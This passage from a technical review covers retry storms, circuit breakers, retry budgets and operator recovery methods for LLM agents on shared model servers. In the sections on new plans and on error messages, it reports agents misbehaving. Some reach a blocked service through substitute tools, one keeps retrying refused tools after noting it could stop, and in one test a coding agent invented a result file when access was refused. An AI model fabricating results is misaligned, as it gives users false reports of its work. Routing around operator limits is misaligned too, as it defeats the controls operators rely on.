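| Coalescing, with cancellation delayed by 10 seconds | All, some late | 89% on time, the rest late |
| vLLM queue limit of 100 | 41% | All, or all but one |
| Proxy limit of 100 with cancellation, newest first | 93–94%, many late | Service returned |

Zhang and Wang ran these controls in separate groups of tests, so small differences between rows mean little. The retry budget and coalescing also restored service on the other two models, and again only coalescing answered every call from the surge.

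The budget saves later calls by letting earlier ones fail. When the proxy refuses a retry, it sends the client a wait time, and the client gives up if that time is more than two minutes. The budget worked better with cancellation because vLLM could skip abandoned calls and reach newer ones sooner. Cancelling abandoned work is therefore worthwhile once something else limits retries.

However, immediate cancellation prevented coalescing because it ended the running work before the retry arrived, so service did not return. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds solved this because the clients always retried within three seconds. The proxy never had to cancel anything in those runs, so they do not show how well delayed cancellation cleans up after clients that leave for good.

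Coalescing is more useful for an agent that cannot finish its task without an answer, while a retry budget with cancellation may be better for an application that cannot use a late answer. A proxy that uses both methods should check whether the requested work is already running before it counts a retry against the budget. When Zhang and Wang's proxy checked the budget first, it refused more than a thousand retries per run, and over half of those could have joined work that was already running.

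Coalescing requires every attempt at a call to carry the same identifier. OpenAI's Python library numbers its retries but doesn't create such an identifier, though it repeats one that the calling program adds. Every attempt must also reach the proxy that holds the running work, which is hard to arrange when several proxies share the traffic.

A queue limit needs no identifier, but its size matters. With a limit of 338 waiting or running calls, about as many as the server could complete in 120 seconds, only one of two runs recovered in each setting. With a limit of 100, the wait is about 36 seconds, and both runs recovered as early as the recovery rule allowed. The server refused more of the surge at the lower limit, so this control has the lowest figure in the table.

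Limiting the proxy to 100 outstanding calls did not restore service by itself, because the excess calls waited in the proxy's own queue. Service returned when the proxy took the newest calls first, since a call that has just arrived still has most of its 120 seconds left. Zhang and Wang note that Facebook's services switch to the same order when a queue forms.

In all 80 runs that recovered, the proxy created new work at a rate below the server's capacity. One run at 0.98 times capacity did not recover, so staying just below capacity does not guarantee recovery. The volume of attempts did not distinguish the runs that recovered from those that did not, because a control can let clients retry often as long as it keeps the retries from becoming work. Operators should therefore count the work a proxy creates as well as the requests it receives.

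The evidence covers one version of vLLM on one type of GPU, with most conditions run two to four times. The prompts were synthetic and the clients were open-loop, whereas an agent waits for an answer before making its next call. Zhang and Wang estimate that if clients waited 600 seconds before timing out, a surge would have to leave a backlog of about ten minutes of work before the same loop could start.

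*RetryGuard* (2025) reports that suppressing harmful retries during long periods of trouble made retry storms 98% smaller in a test on AWS. In a second system, it cut the peak number of server copies by two thirds. Neither system used language models, so these results support limiting retries in general but not any particular setting for agents.

### Whether waiting longer helps

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failed attempt, typically twice as long as before. Jitter makes the wait partly random, so that clients that failed together do not all retry at the same time. Most AWS client libraries support both, according to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*.

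In Pandey and Singh's test, a hundred clients all retried every two seconds. Jitter would have spread out these retries but not brought them within the provider's limit of 15 requests a minute, which would have required each client to retry only about once every seven minutes. Zhang and Wang's clients used random waits of up to three seconds, and their servers still got stuck.

Researchers and engineers disagree about how much backoff helps. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that it eliminates the failure in their simulated retry storm. Brooker argues in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that it does little in a long overload if new clients keep arriving. In Brooker's simulation of that case, backoff had almost no effect on the extra load from retries.

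In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, 30 new requests arrive per step, the server can handle 35, and clients first retry after four steps. Suppose the wait for each request doubles after every retry, from 4 steps to 8 and then to 16. While the queue takes more than four steps to clear, clients still retry every new request at least once. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step, so the queue keeps growing, though more slowly than with fixed waits.

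Backoff ends this storm if new requests also start with the longer wait. The model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues comes close to this, because one program represents all the clients and raises its timeout until the server has caught up. Brooker's clients are independent, and a new one cannot detect that the others have backed off. The two conclusions can therefore both be right for their own systems, but most agent systems are more like Brooker's unless their agents share a proxy.

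The effect of waiting before the first retry depends on how the wait compares with the time the server needs to clear its backlog. Zhang and Wang's server needed about eight minutes when nobody retried. A wait that long would have kept the retries away until the queue was short, but a three-second wait made almost no difference.

Backoff works much better with a fixed group of clients that each do one thing at a time, because a waiting client also postpones its next piece of work. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* gives an example of many programs submitting jobs to one queue. Throughput fell to zero at about 400 clients with fixed retries but stayed fairly high with backoff.

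An agent session resembles one of those clients, but new sessions keep starting, as in Brooker's argument. Backoff may also worsen the cache problem described in the section on slow sessions. Suppose backoff adds a minute to each of the 33 calls in a session, so that the session lasts 33 minutes longer. If 3.3 sessions start every minute, about 110 more sessions will be open at once, which is more than enough to overfill the cache of Lu and colleagues' test server.

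MongoDB's *Client Backpressure*, a 2026 specification for its client libraries, limits retries when a server reports that it is overloaded. By default, the libraries now retry at most twice, after average waits of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. These waits can spread out a brief spike but are far too short for a long overload.

MongoDB had planned to enforce a retry budget with a token bucket, in which each successful request adds a fraction of a token and each retry removes a whole one. The first release leaves out the bucket, although the specification states that allowing a fixed number of retries without one can lead to retry storms as overload grows.

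### Circuit breakers, deadlines and priority

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after too many have failed, then lets a few through later to check whether the service works again. AWS recommends one for every outside service that an agent uses. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, part of its guidance for building agents, calls such automatic cutoffs "the single most effective control" against cascading failure. Its example settings block a tool when half of its calls fail within 60 seconds, or after five timeouts in a row, and try it again after 30 seconds. AWS gives no test results for these numbers.

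The effect of such a setting depends on whether each agent counts its own failures or all the agents share one breaker. With a timeout of 120 seconds, an agent that makes one call at a time needs ten minutes to record five timeouts in a row. In the kind of overload Zhang and Wang describe, a shared breaker would record five within seconds.

A breaker that blocks every call gives an overloaded server time to empty its queue, but it may also cut off users who had no problem. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes a database that keeps customers from A to H on one machine and the rest on others. If only the first machine is overloaded, opening the breaker stops service for everyone, while leaving it closed does not reduce that machine's load. Clients usually know too little about a service's internal structure to tell which calls would still succeed.

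Some engineers therefore use a breaker that blocks only retries. This avoids cutting off healthy parts of a service, but the server can then recover only if first attempts alone are few enough. It can recover when they arrive at 0.6 times its capacity. If the server lost half its capacity, the same first attempts would amount to 1.2 times what remained, and the operator would have to shed some of them as well.

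If a request carries its deadline, every layer can check how much time the original caller has left. If a user needs an answer within ten minutes and eight have passed, a tool's client library should not begin five minutes of retries. MongoDB's libraries, for example, stop retrying if the wait before the next attempt would run past the deadline.

Deadlines alone may not restore service. When Zhang and Wang's proxy refused attempts predicted to miss their deadline, vLLM still accepted work at 1.08 times capacity, and the server did not recover. The proxy's estimates were apparently slightly too optimistic, and under a continuing overload even a small excess is enough to prevent recovery.

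Farahbakhsh and colleagues think it is better to serve first attempts before retries than to rely on backoff. In their model, the server can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, so it answers the new requests before their clients need to retry. It can use the remaining capacity of five requests per step to clear old retries. Zhang and Wang did not test this priority, but their newest-first order is the closest to it and suggests that it could work on a model server.

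Retry priority has a weakness in agent systems. A client library can label its own retries, but when an agent makes a new plan after a failure, the resulting call looks like a first attempt, so the server would move it to the front of the queue.

The IEEE Computer Society repeats the common advice to let only one or two layers of a system retry, but the same difficulty limits how well this works. In the earlier example of a step that could produce 18 requests, the maximum falls to six if the framework stops retrying. That maximum still includes a doubling from the model's second plan, which no retry setting removes.

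### When a new plan reaches the same service

Suppose an agent can reach a company's document service through a search tool, a page-opening tool, or a terminal. The service becomes overloaded, and a breaker blocks the search tool. The agent reads the error and starts opening the pages one by one instead. The breaker has worked as intended, but the service is still overloaded.

How often this would happen depends on the software around the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* examined 1,302 failed calls. Agents run by a program that plans several steps at once switched to another tool after 68% of failures. With LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, the same models switched after 33% and more often stopped calling tools. The other tools did not necessarily use the failed service, so these figures don't measure how often agents return to an overloaded service.

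The models' written reasoning suggests that they are unlikely to recognise the problem themselves. In the planning program's records, the larger model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then varied the call or tried a related tool. The examined records contain no case of a model correctly distinguishing a permanent fault from a temporary one. In another case, an agent whose three tools had all refused access noted that it could stop, but kept trying until it ran out of turns.

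A breaker therefore has to count failures per service, whichever tool sends the calls. For example, 200 agents might each have three tools that call the document service, with a separate breaker for each tool that opens after five failures. The agents can then send 3,000 failing calls before the last breaker opens. A single breaker shared by all the agents would open after five failures, though calls already sent could still fail.

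Such a breaker fits most naturally in a proxy that every call to the service must pass through, including calls from a terminal. A tool's name is not enough to identify the service behind it, because many tools are thin wrappers around other companies' web services. An engineer can test the proxy by blocking one tool, asking the agent to get the same information another way, and checking whether any request reaches the service.

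### Budgets for one task and for all agents

A per-task budget limits how much an agent may do to recover from failures. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes separate counters for retries, new plans, substitute tools and switches to a stronger model, as well as limits on time and cost. Failed recovery attempts also count against the budget. When it runs out, the system returns a partial result, requests help or ends the task.

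A retry limit stops a single agent from looping forever, and it covers replanning because the program around the model counts every new plan. Ordinary step limits are often too loose for this. The planning program in the fault tests allowed 40 rounds, and one agent made 12 calls in a row to a tool that kept failing.

A budget per task cannot by itself keep the total load within a service's capacity. If 1,000 agents may each make five extra calls, they can send 5,000 extra calls in total, however badly the service is doing. A task that gives up early avoids the calls it would have made later. But if a user or a supervising program restarts it, the new task starts with a full budget, so the program needs to carry over what is left of the old one.

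A shared budget puts all agents under one limit. Part of the case for sharing comes from Brooker's *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), which simulated the same traffic from 10, 100 and 1,000 independent clients. Each client had its own token bucket, which started full and gained a tenth of a token for each successful call. With many small clients, the buckets emptied so slowly that the clients retried almost as if they had no limit. Circuit breakers opened too early, because each client judged the service from only a few calls.

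Agent sessions are clients of this kind. They are numerous and short, and each detects only its own failures. If every session starts with a bucket of ten retry tokens, 1,000 sessions can send 10,000 retries before the limit takes full effect, whereas a single shared bucket of the same size allows ten.

Zhang and Wang applied a single retry budget to all clients of the proxy, so their experiment is the best evidence for a shared limit in front of a model server. The proxy could identify retries because the clients repeated identical calls. If an agent replanned after a failure and sent a different call, that call would count as a first attempt, and every ten such calls would allow one more retry. If each failing call led to three replanned calls, load would grow from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity without using any of the budget.

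A limit on total work does not have this gap, because it applies to both retries and new plans. vLLM's queue limit of 100 restored service without identifying which calls were retries. Such a limit should probably also work for replanned calls, since a server can refuse them with as little work as any others, but nobody has tested this with agents that react to the refusals.

*HiveMind* adjusts such a limit automatically, using a proxy that all agents share. The proxy allows a few more simultaneous calls while answers are quick, and multiplies the limit by a fraction when answers become slow or the provider returns an error. If that fraction is one half, three errors in a row reduce the limit from 64 calls to 8. Both *HiveMind* and CONCUR borrow this method from Internet congestion control. It is useful when the operator cannot see how much capacity the provider has left.

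### Errors that tell the model to stop

When a proxy refuses a request, the model receives an error message, and the wording of that message affects what the model does next. In Xu and Wu's tests on a rate limit, agents made an average of 0.37 further tool calls after the message "Wait before retrying" and 1.42 after a message that told them to call the same tool again. In a long overload, the second message could therefore lead to almost four times as many calls.

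Woo and colleagues tested how models respond to an error that retrying cannot fix, and found that the position of a message can matter more than how strongly it is worded. When they replaced the failed call with a note in the user's earlier message, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note ended "Do not call any tool again." When they instead kept the failed call and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with neither change, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the new message followed it.

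A clear stop message also made a coding agent more honest in their small test with a service that refused access. Without the message, the agent invented a result file in a third to a half of its runs. With it, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. An operator who blocks access to a service should therefore tell the agents, even if the block already prevents further calls.

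A message that tells a model to retry when it should stop could make matters worse, and software often fails to interpret errors correctly. Woo and colleagues' program, run on test tasks it had not seen, gave correct advice for 30% of explicit errors, wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. Its note also appeared for only one turn, after which the model saw the original error again. Liu and colleagues found that the order of the options in a prompt changes how often some models retry. Wording is therefore too unreliable to be the only limit on retries.

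| Option | What it can stop | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per task | One agent that loops or keeps replanning | Published designs; no test of whether a shared service recovers |
| Shared retry budget | Labelled or identical retries from all agents | Zhang and Wang's experiments on three models |
| Shared limit on total work | Retries and new plans alike | Zhang and Wang's queue limit on one model, without replanning |
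| Breaker on the service | Calls through any tool | AWS's recommendation of breakers; Brooker's simulations, with clear drawbacks |
| Error that says to stop | Further attempts by models that comply | Controlled tests of single agents; results vary by model |

### Combining the limits

AWS's *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* combines several of these options. It recommends a retry budget for each agent session and cutoffs that a policy system enforces outside the model, so the agent cannot override them. It also recommends storing tool results and reusing them for later calls, even when the same request is worded differently. Reusing results could replace some replanned calls, but it offers little protection if the service fails before returning a result that can be reused.

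AWS also suggests sending a blocked tool's work to a substitute, and then to a person if the substitute fails too. This keeps tasks going, but the substitute needs enough spare capacity or a limit of its own, as in the earlier example of two search tools.

A proxy in front of a shared service could apply the limits in this order:

1. If the same call is already running, attach the new attempt to it.
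2. If too little time remains before the caller's deadline, refuse the attempt.
3. If the attempt is a retry, charge it to the budget that all agents share.
4. If the service already has as much work as it can finish in time, refuse the attempt, whether or not it is a retry.
5. With each refusal, tell the model that the service is unavailable through any tool, and whether to stop or use a named substitute.

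Zhang and Wang's results support attaching retries before counting them against the budget. They did not test a queue limit together with coalescing, and none of their clients could replan. An engineer who adopts the whole sequence should therefore test it with live agents and a service that fails for several minutes. The test should focus most on the fourth step, because only that step limits calls from new plans as well as retries.

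## Recognising the stuck state and recovering from it

Limits on retries work best when they are in place before an overload. If a system has no such limits, or gets stuck because of its cache, an operator has to notice the failure and end it. The failure can be hard to notice because stuck and busy systems both have slow responses, long queues and hardware running at full speed.

A system is probably stuck if the trigger is gone, users are starting new tasks at the usual rate, and goodput is still low. A healthy system can also have low goodput while it catches up, so the operator should check whether the backlog is shrinking. If it hasn't shrunk at all after ten minutes, even though the server should have capacity to spare at that load, a feedback loop is the likely reason.

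### Measurements that mislead

High utilisation is weak evidence of whether a server is stuck, because a stuck server is also busy. Huang and Liu ran the open model Qwen3-8B on vLLM with one GPU and a cache of 400,000 tokens. New sessions arrived at 126 an hour, about 70% of what the server could handle with a working cache. A five-minute burst raised arrivals to 2.5 times that rate. In 9 of 12 pairs of runs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded, as the section on testing described. The stuck servers were processing 16 to 32 requests at once with their cache memory 83% to 100% full, but most of the work was recomputation.

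Request counts can mislead in either direction. A retry storm raises them, which can look like a surge in demand. When the cache has failed, they can fall, because agents waiting for slow answers make fewer calls, and this can look like low demand. Huang and Liu's stuck servers completed about 0.4 calls a second, although the arriving sessions needed about 0.9.

High memory use can be misleading about which part of the system is the bottleneck. After the larger surge in Lu and colleagues' hardware test, the decode stage's memory was 97% full, but the server was generating only half as many answers at once as in the run without a surge. Requests still waiting for prefill had reserved two thirds of the memory. Adding decode GPUs would have made room for more waiting requests without restoring the cache.

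Huang and Liu recommend watching the cache hit rate, and the number of open sessions compared with the number whose conversations fit in the cache. The difference was obvious in the nine pairs where only the burst run got stuck:

| Near the end of the run | Without a burst | With a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Cache hit rate | 0.95 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Open sessions | 5–9 | 109–159 |

The remaining hits came from instructions that every session shared. At the average conversation length, the cache could hold about 18 sessions.

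The comparison with cache size also gives an earlier warning. In one pair of runs, the open conversations needed about 0.6 times the cache's size before the burst, 1.4 times five minutes after the burst ended, and 4.8 times by the end of the run. In the run without a burst, the ratio never exceeded 0.83.

These signs should carry over to other serving programs, though the size of burst that makes them get stuck differs. On SGLang, all four runs with the longer burst got stuck and all four partner runs stayed healthy. After a two-minute doubling of arrivals, SGLang recovered in all four runs, while vLLM stayed stuck in 4 of 10.

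### Twitter's load test

An operator can check for the stuck state without knowing about the loop, by comparing the system's current behaviour with its behaviour at the same load before the trouble began. The peak-load test at Twitter, mentioned in the section on testing, is an example.

In that failure, a longer queue made Java do more memory clean-up, which slowed requests and lengthened the queue further. In the twelve minutes after engineers shed load for the second time, load was more than 20% lower than at minute 40, before the failure. Yet the queue was more than 50% longer, Java was spending more time on clean-up, and the success rate was still falling, so load alone could not explain the worse performance. The restart that ended the failure would have emptied the queue.

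Huang and colleagues estimated the queue length from other measurements, so those figures are approximate. They supported their explanation with data from three normal days, when longer queues coincided with longer clean-up even at similar loads. The incident set off internal alerts but was far from an outage, partly because engineers were watching the service closely.

### How far load has to fall

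For the system to recover, load has to fall below what it can complete in its degraded state. Reducing load to its normal level, or even to half of the system's normal capacity, may not be enough.

Without its cache, Huang and Liu's server could complete only about 46 sessions an hour, down from about 180. In the paired runs, about 126 new sessions arrived each hour. If an operator turned away a third of them, 84 an hour would remain, which is less than half the server's normal capacity but almost twice what the stuck server can finish. The operator would have to turn away nearly two thirds to stop the backlog growing.

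Clearing the backlog takes longer still. When Huang and Liu cut arrivals to 22 an hour, the remaining work fell by about 900 seconds of server time per hour. In their recovery tests, a newly stuck server had 421 to 831 calls left to serve, or very roughly 1,300 to 2,600 seconds of work without a cache. Clearing that backlog at the same rate would take one and a half to three hours. The cache did not start working again in any of the runs with reduced arrivals, most of which continued for about 100 minutes after the cut.

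How far load must be cut also depends on how bad the failure is. Lu and colleagues simulated a server with extra cache memory that could sustain 16.5 sessions a minute. They ran it at half that rate, then subjected it to a 300% surge. When arrivals then fell to 3.3 a minute, the server recovered in all three repetitions. At about 5 or 6.6 a minute, it stayed stuck in two of three. After a 100% surge, the same server recovered at every arrival rate they tried.

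A much smaller cut in arrivals may end a retry storm if the server still works at full speed. In the main example from Alvaro and colleagues, reducing arrivals from 9.5 requests a second to 8 was enough.

When retries are sustaining the overload, the operator can also raise the safe load instead of lowering the actual one. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second, its users send 400, and clients retry each failed request up to three times. The safe load is 250, because each request may be sent four times. Cutting the limit to one retry raises the safe load to 500, so the server can recover without turning any user away. Adding capacity also raises the safe load, but Huang and colleagues point out that losing a cache with a 99% hit rate can multiply the load behind it by 100, and few operators can add that much capacity during an incident.

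### Holding back new sessions or pausing old ones

Huang and Liu tested several controls for recovering a stuck server. They doubled arrivals from 144 to 288 sessions an hour for four minutes, waited six minutes, then switched on a control and watched for another 40 minutes. Each control ran in a gateway, a program between the agents and the model server, so the server needed no changes.

One control held back new sessions while 16 or more were active, but let existing sessions continue. The others also paused existing sessions. The gateway could hold an agent's next model call and put the session in a queue, and the server could then discard that session's text to make room for others.

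| Control | Stuck runs that recovered | Time to recovery | Completed, of sessions arriving in the next 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – | None |
| Hold back new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes | 0–92% |
| Pause sessions, with a limit that adapts to response times | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes | 50–100% |
| Pause sessions, with a limit set in sessions | 7 of 7 | At most 6 minutes | All |
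| Pause sessions, with a limit set in tokens | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes | All |

A run counted as recovered once its hit rate reached 0.8 and stayed there. The number of stuck runs differs between controls because the same arrivals did not always leave the server stuck. Seven arrival sequences left it stuck under every control. Of those seven runs, one recovered when new sessions were held back, and all seven recovered when sessions were paused based on either of the last two limits. If the two approaches were equally good, a difference this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time.

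Recovery is slow if the gateway only holds back new sessions, because the existing ones still compete for the cache. At the stuck server's rate of about 0.4 calls a second, 421 to 831 remaining calls take roughly 15 to 40 minutes. When most sessions were paused, the rest fit in the cache and the server completed 1.06 to 1.27 calls a second. At that rate, the same calls would take 6 to 13 minutes if no new sessions arrived. Most agents therefore finish sooner, even though the gateway makes some of them wait.

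The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of holding back new sessions. That control allowed 16 active sessions, close to the 18 that fit in the cache, while the session limit with pausing admitted sessions only up to 14. A lower limit for the first control might have rescued more runs, but the existing sessions would still have had to finish slowly first.

Even with the best control, sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the failure started took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that never got stuck. When the gateway only held back new sessions, 317 of 349 sessions had not finished by the end of the test.

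Serving sessions in a fixed order of priority may have much the same effect as pausing. Lu and colleagues simulated switching on their controller, BASIN, after a collapse. Removing the fixed session priority from the server's queues cut goodput by 64%, while removing the limit on new sessions did no harm. Low-priority sessions probably wait so long in the queue that they are effectively paused.

### Measuring the limit in tokens

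The successful token limit, which Huang and Liu call a budgeter, adds up the current conversation lengths of all active sessions and leaves room for their next answers. The gateway pauses sessions while the total exceeds 95% of the cache. It resumes a paused session only if the total would stay at or below 75%.

For a cache of 400,000 tokens, those thresholds are 380,000 and 300,000. If 40 sessions average 22,000 tokens each, the gateway pauses 23 of them, leaves 17 active, and readmits none until the total has fallen far enough. Conversations keep growing, so without the gap between thresholds the gateway would have to pause a session soon after letting another in. About 14 active sessions fit under the lower threshold, and each call adds 1,300 tokens, so every session can make about four more calls before the total reaches the upper one.

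Setting a limit on the number of sessions requires assuming how long they will be. With the larger model Qwen3-32B and recorded session lengths, a session limit based on a lighter load did not free any of three stuck servers, while the token limit freed all three in under five minutes. In another test, the sessions arriving were short at first and long later, with no burst. Limits of 22 or 34 sessions worked for the short sessions, but the server got stuck after the change. Limits of 10 or 14 prevented that, but during the short-session phase the slowest tenth of sessions waited at least 0.7 to 13 minutes to start, depending on the run.

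The exact thresholds seem less important. Huang and Liu tried thresholds of 65% and 85%, then 85% and 98%, and all the stuck runs they repeated recovered in under five minutes.

Restoring the cache does not guarantee that the backlog will clear. In a longer test with Qwen3-32B, the token limit brought the hit rate back to at least 0.92, but about 1.5 sessions arrived each minute and the server completed only 0.7 to 1.3, so the queue kept growing slowly. The operator of such a server would have to add capacity or refuse some tasks.

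### What each action costs

An operator can refuse new work, pause agents, end them or restart the server. The later actions in this list generally destroy more work.

| Action | When it helps | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new sessions | The backlog is growing | Tasks that users have to submit again |
| Pause agents between calls | Open conversations exceed the cache | Time, and usually one recomputation per agent |
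| End agents | Nobody needs the result, or pausing is impossible | Unsaved progress, and perhaps a half-finished change |
| Restart the server | It is deadlocked, trapped in memory clean-up or full of abandoned requests | Answers in progress and the whole cache |

To reduce load, a gateway has to refuse whole agent sessions rather than individual calls. On an ordinary website, an operator can drop half of all requests at random, and the other half will succeed. If a gateway did that to agents that each need 25 calls, almost none would finish without a refusal, and their retries would add load.

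Pausing an agent wastes less server time than ending it and starting a new one. On Huang and Liu's hardware, recomputing a conversation halfway through a session took about two seconds. A complete session needs about 20 seconds of server time with a working cache, so ending an agent halfway and starting again would waste about ten seconds. The new agent would also repeat its tool calls, some of which may have changed files or sent messages.

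A pause just before a model call doesn't interrupt a tool, because the tool has already returned its result. It can still leave a larger job half done if, for example, the agent has updated only three of five files or holds a lock that other agents need. Huang and Liu replayed conversation lengths and delays without running real tools, so their tests could not reveal such problems. If an agent holds a shared lock, the gateway should probably let it finish the step that needs the lock before pausing it.

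Pauses can also trigger timeouts. Huang and Liu's clients never retried, but an agent whose client times out after 120 seconds would resend its call several times during an eight-minute pause. The gateway could attach those retries to the call it is already holding, using the coalescing method from the previous section. Alternatively, the agent framework could hold the call until the gateway has room.

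Ending agents restores service quickly. In Lu and colleagues' test, it returned within two minutes. The burst sessions they ended were artificial, so nothing of value was lost. In a real population, the obvious agents to end are those whose users have left and duplicates that a supervising program started. The operator must stop that program from restarting the duplicates, or the load will return.

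Restarting the server is the usual remedy for a memory clean-up loop like Twitter's. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* suggests restarting in that case, and also for deadlocks and stuck requests that have no deadline. It advises engineers to identify the cause first, then try restarting one server before slowly restarting the others, because a restart can make an outage worse if the problem is an empty cache.

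Restarting a stuck model server loses little useful cache, but the agents return with the same long conversations and find nothing stored. Huang and Liu imitated a restart on healthy servers, not stuck ones. One of five runs got stuck, and it was the run in which the most sessions arrived while the cache was refilling. With the token limit switched on, none of three runs got stuck.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues observe that incident reports repeatedly describe live failures ending only through drastic measures, such as restarts or cutting off communication. Pausing agents is a milder remedy, at least for the cache loop.

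### The order in which to act

For a population of agents on a shared model server, the evidence supports roughly this order:

1. Repair the trigger if it is still present, and stop work that can wait, such as scheduled background agents.
2. Hold back new sessions and limit retries, so that the backlog stops growing.
3. If the hit rate is low, pause agents between calls until the remaining conversations fit in the cache.
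4. If goodput is still low, end agents whose results nobody needs.
5. Restart the server if it makes no progress, keeping most agents paused until it is running again.

An operator who finds a deadlock or a memory clean-up loop can go straight to the restart. If the hit rate is normal and most requests are repeats, the problem is a retry storm, so the second step matters more than the third. The order is a judgement based on separate experiments, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on working agents.

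Acting early matters more than choosing the best response, because even a good controller such as BASIN takes a long time to clear the backlog if it starts late. Operators should therefore prepare the pause control in advance and set an alarm for when open conversations nearly fill the cache.

### Letting agents back in

If every paused agent returns at once, the surge can start the failure again. When a service's servers keep crashing, Google suggests admitting perhaps 1% of traffic, waiting until most servers are healthy, and then raising the load gradually so that caches can refill. It also warns that the failure may recur as traffic returns if engineers have not fixed the original shortage.

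Agents need a slightly different approach, because admitting one session commits the server to all its remaining calls. A session that starts small may have a long conversation twenty minutes later, so the operator should raise the limit according to the total length of open conversations, and wait to see how they grow.

Huang and Liu's gateway readmits paused sessions before new ones, in the order it paused them. It admits them one at a time, and only while the total stays under the lower threshold. Each returning agent usually needs one full recomputation, so thirty returning together would occupy the server for about a minute even if they all fitted. Giving paused sessions priority also lets tasks finish and free their space, whereas new sessions would add conversations that have yet to grow.

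Similarly, BASIN waits until demand for the cache has stayed below 80% of its reference level for a while, then lifts its limit on new sessions in steps. An operator could do the same by hand, pausing each time the hit rate falls. In Huang and Liu's tests with the smaller model, the queued work took 10 to 30 minutes to clear after the cache recovered.

### After service returns

A recovered system is usually back in the vulnerable state, so another trigger can cause the same failure. Huang and Liu applied a burst or emptied the cache in 12 runs with the token limit left on, and the limit prevented a repeat failure in all of them, with no clear loss of throughput in normal operation. When they added 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory to the cache, four of six runs with a burst still got stuck, although the collapse came at least 20 minutes later.

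Some repairs make the next failure worse. After an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database in 2014, engineers decided that its servers had given up too early and should keep retrying an overloaded service. Huang and colleagues warn that unlimited retries can strengthen the loop that causes such outages. After a retry storm at Spotify, engineers recorded more detail about each failed request, which made every retry use more resources in the next incident.

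Similar incidents recurred at Twitter, and engineers responded by making other services faster, changing Java's memory settings or adding servers. Each change made the service less vulnerable, but none removed the link between long queues and memory clean-up. A team can test a repair by repeating the disturbance that left the system stuck, at the same load and for the same length of time.
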